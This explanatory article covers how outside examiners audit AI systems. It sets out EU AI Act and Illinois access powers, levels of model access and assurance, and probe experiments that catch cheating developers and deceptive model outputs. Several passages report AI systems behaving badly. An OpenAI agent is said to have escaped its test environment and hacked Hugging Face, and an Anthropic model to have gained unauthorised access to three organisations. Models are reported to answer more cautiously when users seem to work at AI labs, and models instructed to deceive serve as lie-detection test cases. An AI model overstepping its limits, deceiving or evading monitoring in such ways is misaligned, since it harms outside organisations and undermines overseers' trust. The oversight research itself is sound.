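# Auditor access to AI systems: read-only examination, evidence binders and chain of custody

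## What an examination of an AI system is

In an examination of an AI system, an examiner checks whether a claim about the system or its developer's practices is true. The developer is the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the examiner comes from outside it. Claims range from how much computing power went into training to how a developer decides that a product is ready for release. Much of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing, in which an accounting firm looks at a company's private books and publishes an opinion that investors can use.

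The examination of AI systems is a young practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rigorous auditing of the most capable systems, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first American state law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

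A fairly ordinary claim about an AI system is that "the deployed assistant refuses requests of type X at least 99.9% of the time", where type X might be requests for help with making a nerve agent or writing malicious software. A customer or a legislator might well rely on this claim, which looks precise but takes more work to check than its length suggests.

### Audits and their neighbours

The usual definition of an audit comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published the current edition in May 2026. It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. Criteria are requirements, and they can come from a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. Audit evidence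 consists of records, statements of fact and other verifiable information relevant to the criteria. Auditors compare this evidence with the criteria to reach their findings. Because their time is limited, they work from samples, and how they choose the samples affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

For the refusal claim, the criterion is the 99.9% figure together with definitions of "type X" and "refuses". Without those definitions, auditors have nothing to compare the evidence with. Such definitions are often missing in AI. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Auditors therefore often have little to use as a criterion except the developer's own claim, and if that claim is vague, the audit will be too.

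Companies also audit themselves. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. An examiner can still use an internal audit as evidence to be checked.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes or how often it answers biology questions correctly. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An evaluation team can report a refusal rate of 99.7% and stop there. An auditor has to ask whether the measurement was sound, and then conclude that 99.7% falls short of a 99.9% threshold. Judging the measurement may be the harder task.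 The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers want to measure.

Inspection is an older word from product safety and engineering. The international definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Inspection*, covers the examination of a product, process, service or installation to determine whether it conforms to requirements. That is close to an audit, and writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* treats "algorithm audit" as another name for regulatory inspection. In DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, British regulators use "algorithmic auditing" for everything from reading governance documents to studying an algorithm's inner workings.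 It helps to keep "regulatory inspection" for a compliance check that a public authority carries out under its legal powers. The authority may use the same methods as an auditor, but it chooses its own questions, while an auditor usually works within a scope settled beforehand.

An incident investigation starts from an event and works back to its causes. The "critical safety incidents" in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours, but the report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, so an investigator must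 reconstruct the rest. Averages are of little help in this work, because a model with a refusal rate of 99.9% can still have given a user one harmful answer, and that answer may need an explanation.

Continuous supervision has no natural end date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies. Krywko reports that at Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a similar legislative proposal. AI products change constantly, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and an examiner working inside the company can notice the change. But people who share an office tend to become friends, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita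 professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### Three kinds of examiner

How much an examiner learns depends a good deal on what happens when the developer says no.

A regulator with legal powers is in the strongest position. Where a statute allows it, the regulator can order a developer to produce records or explain its systems, and can impose a penalty or go to court if the developer refuses. Refusal is then itself a violation, whatever the records would have shown. A government body without such a statute has to ask developers for access. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, have both tested models before release, with developers taking part voluntarily.

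When the law requires a developer to hire an auditor, the auditor has a right to access but cannot force the developer to grant it. The clearest example is the Illinois General Assembly's act, which entitles the auditor to access "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

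If such a developer holds material back, the auditor can put the gap on record. The act requires the audit report to describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, and ISO advises auditors to report significant obstacles. The state's attorney general enforces the act. According to Levi and colleagues, penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include failing to have the audit done. The auditor's leverage is therefore a report that records what was missing and an official who can act on it. In the European Union, the comparable examiner is a notified body, which can withhold its approval. It is an independent organisation that a member state designates to check certain high-risk AI systems before they reach the market.

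An evaluator invited by a developer has only a contract to rely on. Brundage and colleagues found that the terms of such contracts are rarely public, that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, and that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. An invited evaluator who is refused something can narrow the conclusions, disclose the refusal if the contract permits it, or withdraw. Withdrawing does the developer little harm unless somebody notices. Invited work can still be serious. Brundage and colleagues count the review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first real audits in the field, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

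Some researchers test a public product on their own initiative. They need nobody's permission, but they see only what the product shows its users.

### What there is to examine

A developer holds many things besides the model that are relevant to a claim, and some of them are not technical. The common phrase "examining the model" leaves these out.

| Item | What it is | What it can reveal about the refusal claim |
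|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts and that turn inputs into outputs | Whether the model in the test was the model in the product |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learned from | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Source code | The programs that train, test and run the model | How the testing software counts a refusal |
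| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer puts before each conversation | Whether the test ran under the instructions that apply to real users |
| Serving configuration | The live product's settings, such as model version, filters and tools | Which safeguards were switched on, and how strict they were |
| Logs | Automatic records of events, usually with times | When a safeguard changed, and who changed it |
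| Transcripts | The sequence of an AI agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs | What the assistant actually did, including refusals that gave half the answer anyway |
| Internal test results | The developer's own measurements, published or not | Earlier runs that came out lower |
| Decisions | Approvals, exceptions and minutes of meetings | Who accepted the figure, and on what evidence |
| Staff | The people who built, tested and approved the system | Where daily practice departs from the written procedure |

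The need for access to staff is easy to overlook. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors first need access to people. He may be overstating this, but auditors do need someone to explain which documents matter.

The serving configuration matters because the refusal claim is about a deployed assistant, which consists of a model and the components and settings around it. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, input and output filters, the routing of requests among several models, sources that the system searches, tools, memory and personal settings. A change to any of these can alter what users get even when the weights stay the same, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift".

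Suppose, for example, that the model on its own refuses 99% of type X requests, and an output filter catches 95% of the harmful answers that remain. The whole system then fails on 1% × 5% of requests, or 0.05%, so it refuses 99.95% and the claim holds. An engineer then relaxes the filter because it has been blocking too many harmless answers, and it now catches only 80% of the harmful ones. The failure rate rises to 0.2%, so the system refuses 99.8% of requests and the claim is false, even though the model has not changed.

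A test of a model alone supports claims only about the model, because the system around it can make it more or less safe in use. A model that behaves worryingly in isolation may be fairly safe behind strong controls. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in a simple chat may still do harm as part of an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by calling one tool after another.

### The questions behind one figure

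An examiner checking the refusal claim has to establish what the developer tested and on which version, who ran the tests, which records exist, and what the developer left out.

What the developer tested depends partly on definitions. A reply that begins with an apology and then supplies most of the recipe could count as a refusal or as a failure. The requests might be blunt, disguised, in another language, or spread over a long conversation. The number of requests also matters, because a system that fails once in a hundred times, ten times the rate the claim allows, still has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 independent test requests without a failure. "Of the time" is ambiguous too, since the rate on a developer's chosen test set may differ from the rate on what real users send.

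The apparent user's identity can also affect the result. Krywko reports that in an August 2026 study, Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied the apparent user. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but even a small effect could invalidate a claim that a model fails no more than once in a thousand times.

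To identify the version tested, the examiner needs the exact model, system prompt, filters and test date, as well as some reason to believe that the same combination is still in use. Developers commonly run several models at once, along with variants for particular customers that may have different guardrails, and a good result for the flagship product does not apply to the rest.

Who ran the test matters because testers differ in their incentives and knowledge. A developer's own safety team knows the system best but may be under pressure to approve it before a launch date. An outside tester has less reason to want a particular result but may have used requests or settings that the developer chose.

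Others can repeat the reasoning only if they have the records. A slide with "99.9%" on it records only a conclusion. To check it, an examiner needs dated records of the requests, the full answers, the score for each answer and the scoring rule, and some assurance that nobody has altered them since.

Omissions are the hardest to detect, because every record that remains can be genuine. Suppose the developer sent 10,000 requests and the assistant failed to refuse 30, a refusal rate of 99.7%. Someone then removes 25 of those failures from the test as "ambiguous", which leaves 5 failures in 9,975 requests and raises the rate to 99.95%. The removals might be reasonable, but an examiner who receives only the remaining 9,975 requests cannot check.

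Published documents seldom settle any of this. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that summarises the model's tests and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, enough detail to judge whether its results generalise, or a way to tell whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. System cards sometimes do not name outside evaluators. The Illinois General Assembly's act calls for public reports to include summaries of risk assessments and their results, but permits redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety.

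Some of that secrecy is justified, since a full list of the requests that got past a filter would also show people how to get past it. Verma and colleagues therefore distinguish transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, its capacity for systematic and independent assessment. A developer can publish very little and still keep everything an auditor would need. It can also publish a long system card that includes the 99.9% figure without stating whether the filter was on.

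## What the law lets examiners demand

An examiner's access to a developer's unpublished records depends partly on the law where the developer does business. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and applied in stages, lets public authorities demand documents, data and access to models. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, formerly Senate Bill 315, gives a right of access to a private auditor whom the developer pays. California and New York also have laws on the most capable models, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups these with frameworks under which developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. Neither state requires an annual outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

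### AI systems in the European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale meet EU rules, usually examines the systems. Its powers are widest over high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, lending and medical devices.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74* requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data sets it used for training, validation and testing. This access is limited to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks. The authority can get it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each member state largely sets its own penalties for refusing a national authority.

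Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the checks that the developer's data and documentation allow, or found them insufficient. Even then, it can demand only the source code "of the high-risk AI system". A developer could argue that this excludes the program that scored its tests. An examiner checking a claim about refusals may want to read that program most, because it contains the rule for counting them.

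In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through a package of amendments, whose official text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists by purpose, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 74 is still in force, but until those dates an authority has no high-risk requirements to check a system against, so it would struggle to show that it needs the source code. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

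The amendments also changed who examines some systems. The European Commission's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and for most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. A typical chatbot from a leading AI company is in the second group. Fairly few duties apply to such a chatbot today, mainly transparency rules and a ban on certain practices, but the AI Office has broad powers to investigate.

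The AI Office can request information from a developer by simple request or by decision. The developer may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. It must answer a request made by decision, and the decision must mention the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice. The AI Office can also order a developer to give access to its systems, explain them, and retain data and documents that may be needed later.

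If written requests fail, officials can inspect. They may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records in any medium, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If the developer obstructs them, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not reconsider whether the inspection is necessary.

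A large developer that defies a binding order can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For incorrect or misleading answers, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

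### General-purpose models

The Commission is the examiner for the model itself, and its main powers are in Articles 91 and 92. Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must draw up under the act and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer faces a fine if it fails to respond or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

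Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do so to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, without having to show that an earlier request fell short. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). The two conditions that bind a national authority do not apply, but the request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for failing to provide access.

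Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may go beyond a customer's account to include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. These implementing rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a developer cannot meet its obligation with a connection too slow to run the tests.

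Another provision lets the Commission require the developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes sense, because a developer who can read the test questions can prepare for them. Disabling the logs also removes an independent record of what the evaluators did, so they need to keep a good record themselves.

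The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their ties to any AI provider, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically rule an expert out, which is perhaps realistic since many evaluators have worked for developers. The developer under examination can object to an expert's appointment, giving reasons, but cannot veto it.

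These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 must comply with the act by August 2027. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a serious risk and a first examination indicates an infringement. It normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a developer gains little by stalling.

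### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the recipients.

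The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little puzzling because the rules for systems let a developer decline a simple request, whereas Lawfare describes a failure to respond under Article 91 as grounds for a fine. A provider that ignored a letter because of its title would be taking a risk.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged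 these insufficient and sent its requests.

Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One difficulty is that the act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and a model that escapes during a test may not be on the market yet. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything that happens before release. Under such an exemption, a developer could withhold from examiners the records of a test that went badly wrong, as long as it had not yet released the model.

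The Commission has shown no sign of accepting the narrow reading. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open as early as that month. The only publicly known uses of the new powers so far are requests for information, which test them much less than a demand for employee-level access to a model would.

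### The Illinois audit

The Illinois act passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin.

The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that meets two conditions. It must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

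Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with one section of the law, not whether a model is safe. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a chemical attack. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The audit would therefore probably cover a claim that an assistant refuses requests about nerve agents, but not a claim about the quality of its medical advice.

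The act gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. It sets no deadline for providing them and names nobody to settle a dispute about what is reasonably necessary. The developer may restrict notes and copies, and may also forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, if it does so to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. An auditor under all these restrictions could read everything and leave with very little to support the report if somebody challenged it later.

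Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". It may redact on the same grounds as in its other public reports, but it must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those grounds permit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and five years afterward.

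State officials see the same redacted report as the public. The developer sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the redactions still apply if they ask for access to the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. The act itself gives officials no power to inspect premises or demand a developer's underlying records.

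The penalties also have a gap, because the list of violations includes failing to have the audit done but not refusing to give the auditor a document. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary documents is not the audit the act requires. The developer would reply that an auditor did the work and signed a report. Until a court decides, the auditor cannot be sure that a refusal has any legal consequence. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers.

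Employees may be a better source of leverage, because one of them might report a developer that withholds a document from its auditor. A developer may not use a contract to stop staff who work on critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general or the agency about a violation, if they have reasonable cause to believe one has occurred.

### Bills and rules about auditors

A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state agency has designated as equivalent, provided that the standard requires independent audits and is at least as strict. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would have to become law and meet those conditions before it could affect audits in Illinois. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current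 Congress ends in January 2027. California's proposed Assure Act also gives nobody a right of access unless the legislature enacts it.

Two other California measures deal with the examiners themselves. SB 813 concerns standards for verification organisations, which check AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors. Such rules address a weakness in Illinois, where the developer chooses the auditor, though the auditor must have "demonstrated competence". Even a registered auditor still needs a statute or contract that obliges the developer to hand over its records.

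### When the developer offers a summary

Suppose the developer that claimed a 99.9% refusal rate offers the examiner a ten-page summary of its test on nerve-agent requests. The examiner wants the 10,000 scored answers, because the summary would not show the 25 "ambiguous" failures that someone removed.

A national authority in the EU would have the clearest right to refuse the summary, since a summary is unlikely to count as "full access" to documentation and testing data. But that right covers only high-risk systems, which general chatbots usually are not. The case would more likely go to the Commission as a question about the model.

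Under Article 91, the dispute would be over whether the scored answers are "necessary". The developer can argue that the summary contains the figure and the method, and that the rest is detail. The Commission can reply that it cannot assess the figure without knowing which answers the developer excluded. The Commission's argument seems stronger, and sending only the summary is also risky for the developer. If the summary leaves out the 25 failures, it may be incomplete or misleading, which is grounds for a fine. If it only lacks detail, the Commission can treat the information as insufficient and move to an evaluation under Article 92, which may require the developer to give access to the model.

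But an evaluation might not produce the missing file. The AI Office could run its own 10,000 requests and find a refusal rate of 99.7%, which would be strong evidence about the current model. It would still need the original records to learn what the developer's staff saw before release and whether they removed the failures honestly. Inspectors can copy records on the developer's premises, but only under the rules on systems, and a claim about nerve agents mainly concerns the duties on models. The AI Office would need to suspect a breach of the rules on systems to justify an inspection.

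The auditor in Illinois has a harder time. The explicit right to unredacted versions of published material does not help, because an unredacted summary still leaves out the underlying results. The auditor has to rely on the general words "reasonably necessary" and argue that nobody can judge whether a statement about catastrophic risk is misleading without seeing the results behind it. The argument is good, but the auditor can make it only to the developer. If the developer refuses, the auditor can describe the gap in the report or decline to sign. Declining puts more pressure on the developer, which then has no valid audit to publish, though it may look for a more accommodating auditor.

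Under the Illinois act, the developer could compromise by letting the auditor read all 10,000 scored answers on its premises without copying them. The auditor could then count the exclusions and read the reasons for them, which would settle most of the dispute. But anyone who later doubted the count would have to ask the developer for the same records.

The table sets out the powers that these laws give.

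| Law | Who may demand, and from whom | What they can demand | Procedure | Applies from | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities, from developers of high-risk systems | Documentation and data sets; source code under two conditions | Reasoned request for source code | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Largely set by each member state |
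| EU AI Act, Article 75a | AI Office, from developers of most systems built on their own general-purpose models, and for AI in the largest platforms | Documents, data, explanations, access to systems, copies of records | Simple request, binding decision or inspection | 2 August 2026 | For defying a binding order, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus periodic penalties |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Commission, from providers of general-purpose models | Required documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance | Request for information | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
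| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission or its appointed experts, from providers of general-purpose models | Access to the model, including source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Decision with reasons and a deadline | 2 August 2026; detailed rules from 10 August | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Illinois act, auditor | Independent auditor, from large frontier developers | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Annual audit, under the developer's security rules | 1 January 2028 | None specified for withholding a document; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to have the audit done |
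| Illinois act, state officials | Attorney general and emergency management agency, from large frontier developers | The audit report, with redactions | Automatic copy, and access on request | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to transmit the report |

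## Levels of access and what each can reveal

Examiners with different kinds of access to an AI model can answer different questions about it. An auditor in Illinois might read every record of a test without sending the model a request, while the European Commission can ask for the model's weights.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software and security testing and adds a fourth, outside-the-box.

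With black-box access, an examiner writes inputs for the system and studies its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside. The examiner might see the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output).

White-box access is full access to the model. The examiner can see the weights, the activations and the gradients. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. The examiner can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" if the examiner can run any such analysis but cannot copy the weights.

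Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deploys the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results. An examiner can have it without any access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the hack of Hugging Face but could not query the main model involved.

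For the claim that an assistant refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, the differences look like this:

| Access | A question the examiner can answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How often does the assistant refuse this set of requests? | How close did it come to answering the ones it refused? |
| Grey-box, with word probabilities | How close did it come to answering the ones it refused? | Can an attack built from the model's gradients get past the refusals? |
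| White-box | Can an attack built from the model's gradients get past the refusals? | Which failures did the developer leave out of its own test? |
| Outside-the-box | Which failures did the developer leave out of its own test? | How does the assistant respond to a request that nobody has tried? |

Writers define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the examiner can also choose the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise. Brundage and colleagues list the model's raw word scores alongside black-box access, while the other two papers would call them grey-box. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access"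 is therefore ambiguous, and it is safer to list what the auditor could see and do.

### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before.

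| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; topics in the training data; the developer's statements about its own test results; how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Word probabilities; filter responses; sampling settings; fine-tuning on the examiner's data | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods; non-public settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
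| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; the filters themselves | Full internal reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the code, under which that period is appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had a week at most. They also found that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in capabilities, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

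These levels describe the access an examiner receives, while Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The AALs cover the company as well as the model.

| Level | Time | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions; raw word scores; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
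| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff across several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; any relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
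| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of hardware and premises at short notice; several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

AL3 and AAL-3 have similar names and both involve white-box access, but an evaluator could finish AL3 work in a few months, while an AAL-3 audit takes years and gives the auditor authority to examine any part of the company. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 would be very difficult at best.

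The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the refusal claim. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the developer's statements without checking them, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, which could show that a figure depends on selecting favourable results.

### An experiment on access, data and compute

Arguments about access often overlook the examiner's need for data and the computing power to analyse it. Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together in three simulated audits.

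For each audit, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that receives what an auditor could see and predicts the answer. They varied access by first showing the probe only the audited model's output, then working inward through its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They measured data as the number of queries or transcripts, and compute as the number of parameters in the probe. They ran every combination of access, data and compute 64 times.

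One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10. The researchers built 1,650 small models and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

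Another task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sent a query, and the developer returned either the model's real response or its response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence.

They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of cheats a detector catches against the share of honest responses it wrongly flags, as the detector's threshold loosens. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen cheat a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing scores 0.50, and perfect separation scores 1.

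With only the model's predictions, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. A yes or no alone does not identify the input that produced it. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

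The researchers also tested a cruder cheat, in which the developer swapped in the nearest input with the opposite prediction, ignoring how confident the model was. The raw score was enough to detect this cheat almost perfectly. The access an examiner needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer cheats.

### Detecting lies

The remaining task used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each had to say whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", was true, and sometimes had instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

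The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The 0.90 result used a summary of the word probabilities, which many people would call grey-box access, and the text alone gave 0.86. The best results needed both the larger set of transcripts and a hidden layer, which together gave 0.98. Deeper layers added little, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

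The averages conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 70B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.98 |

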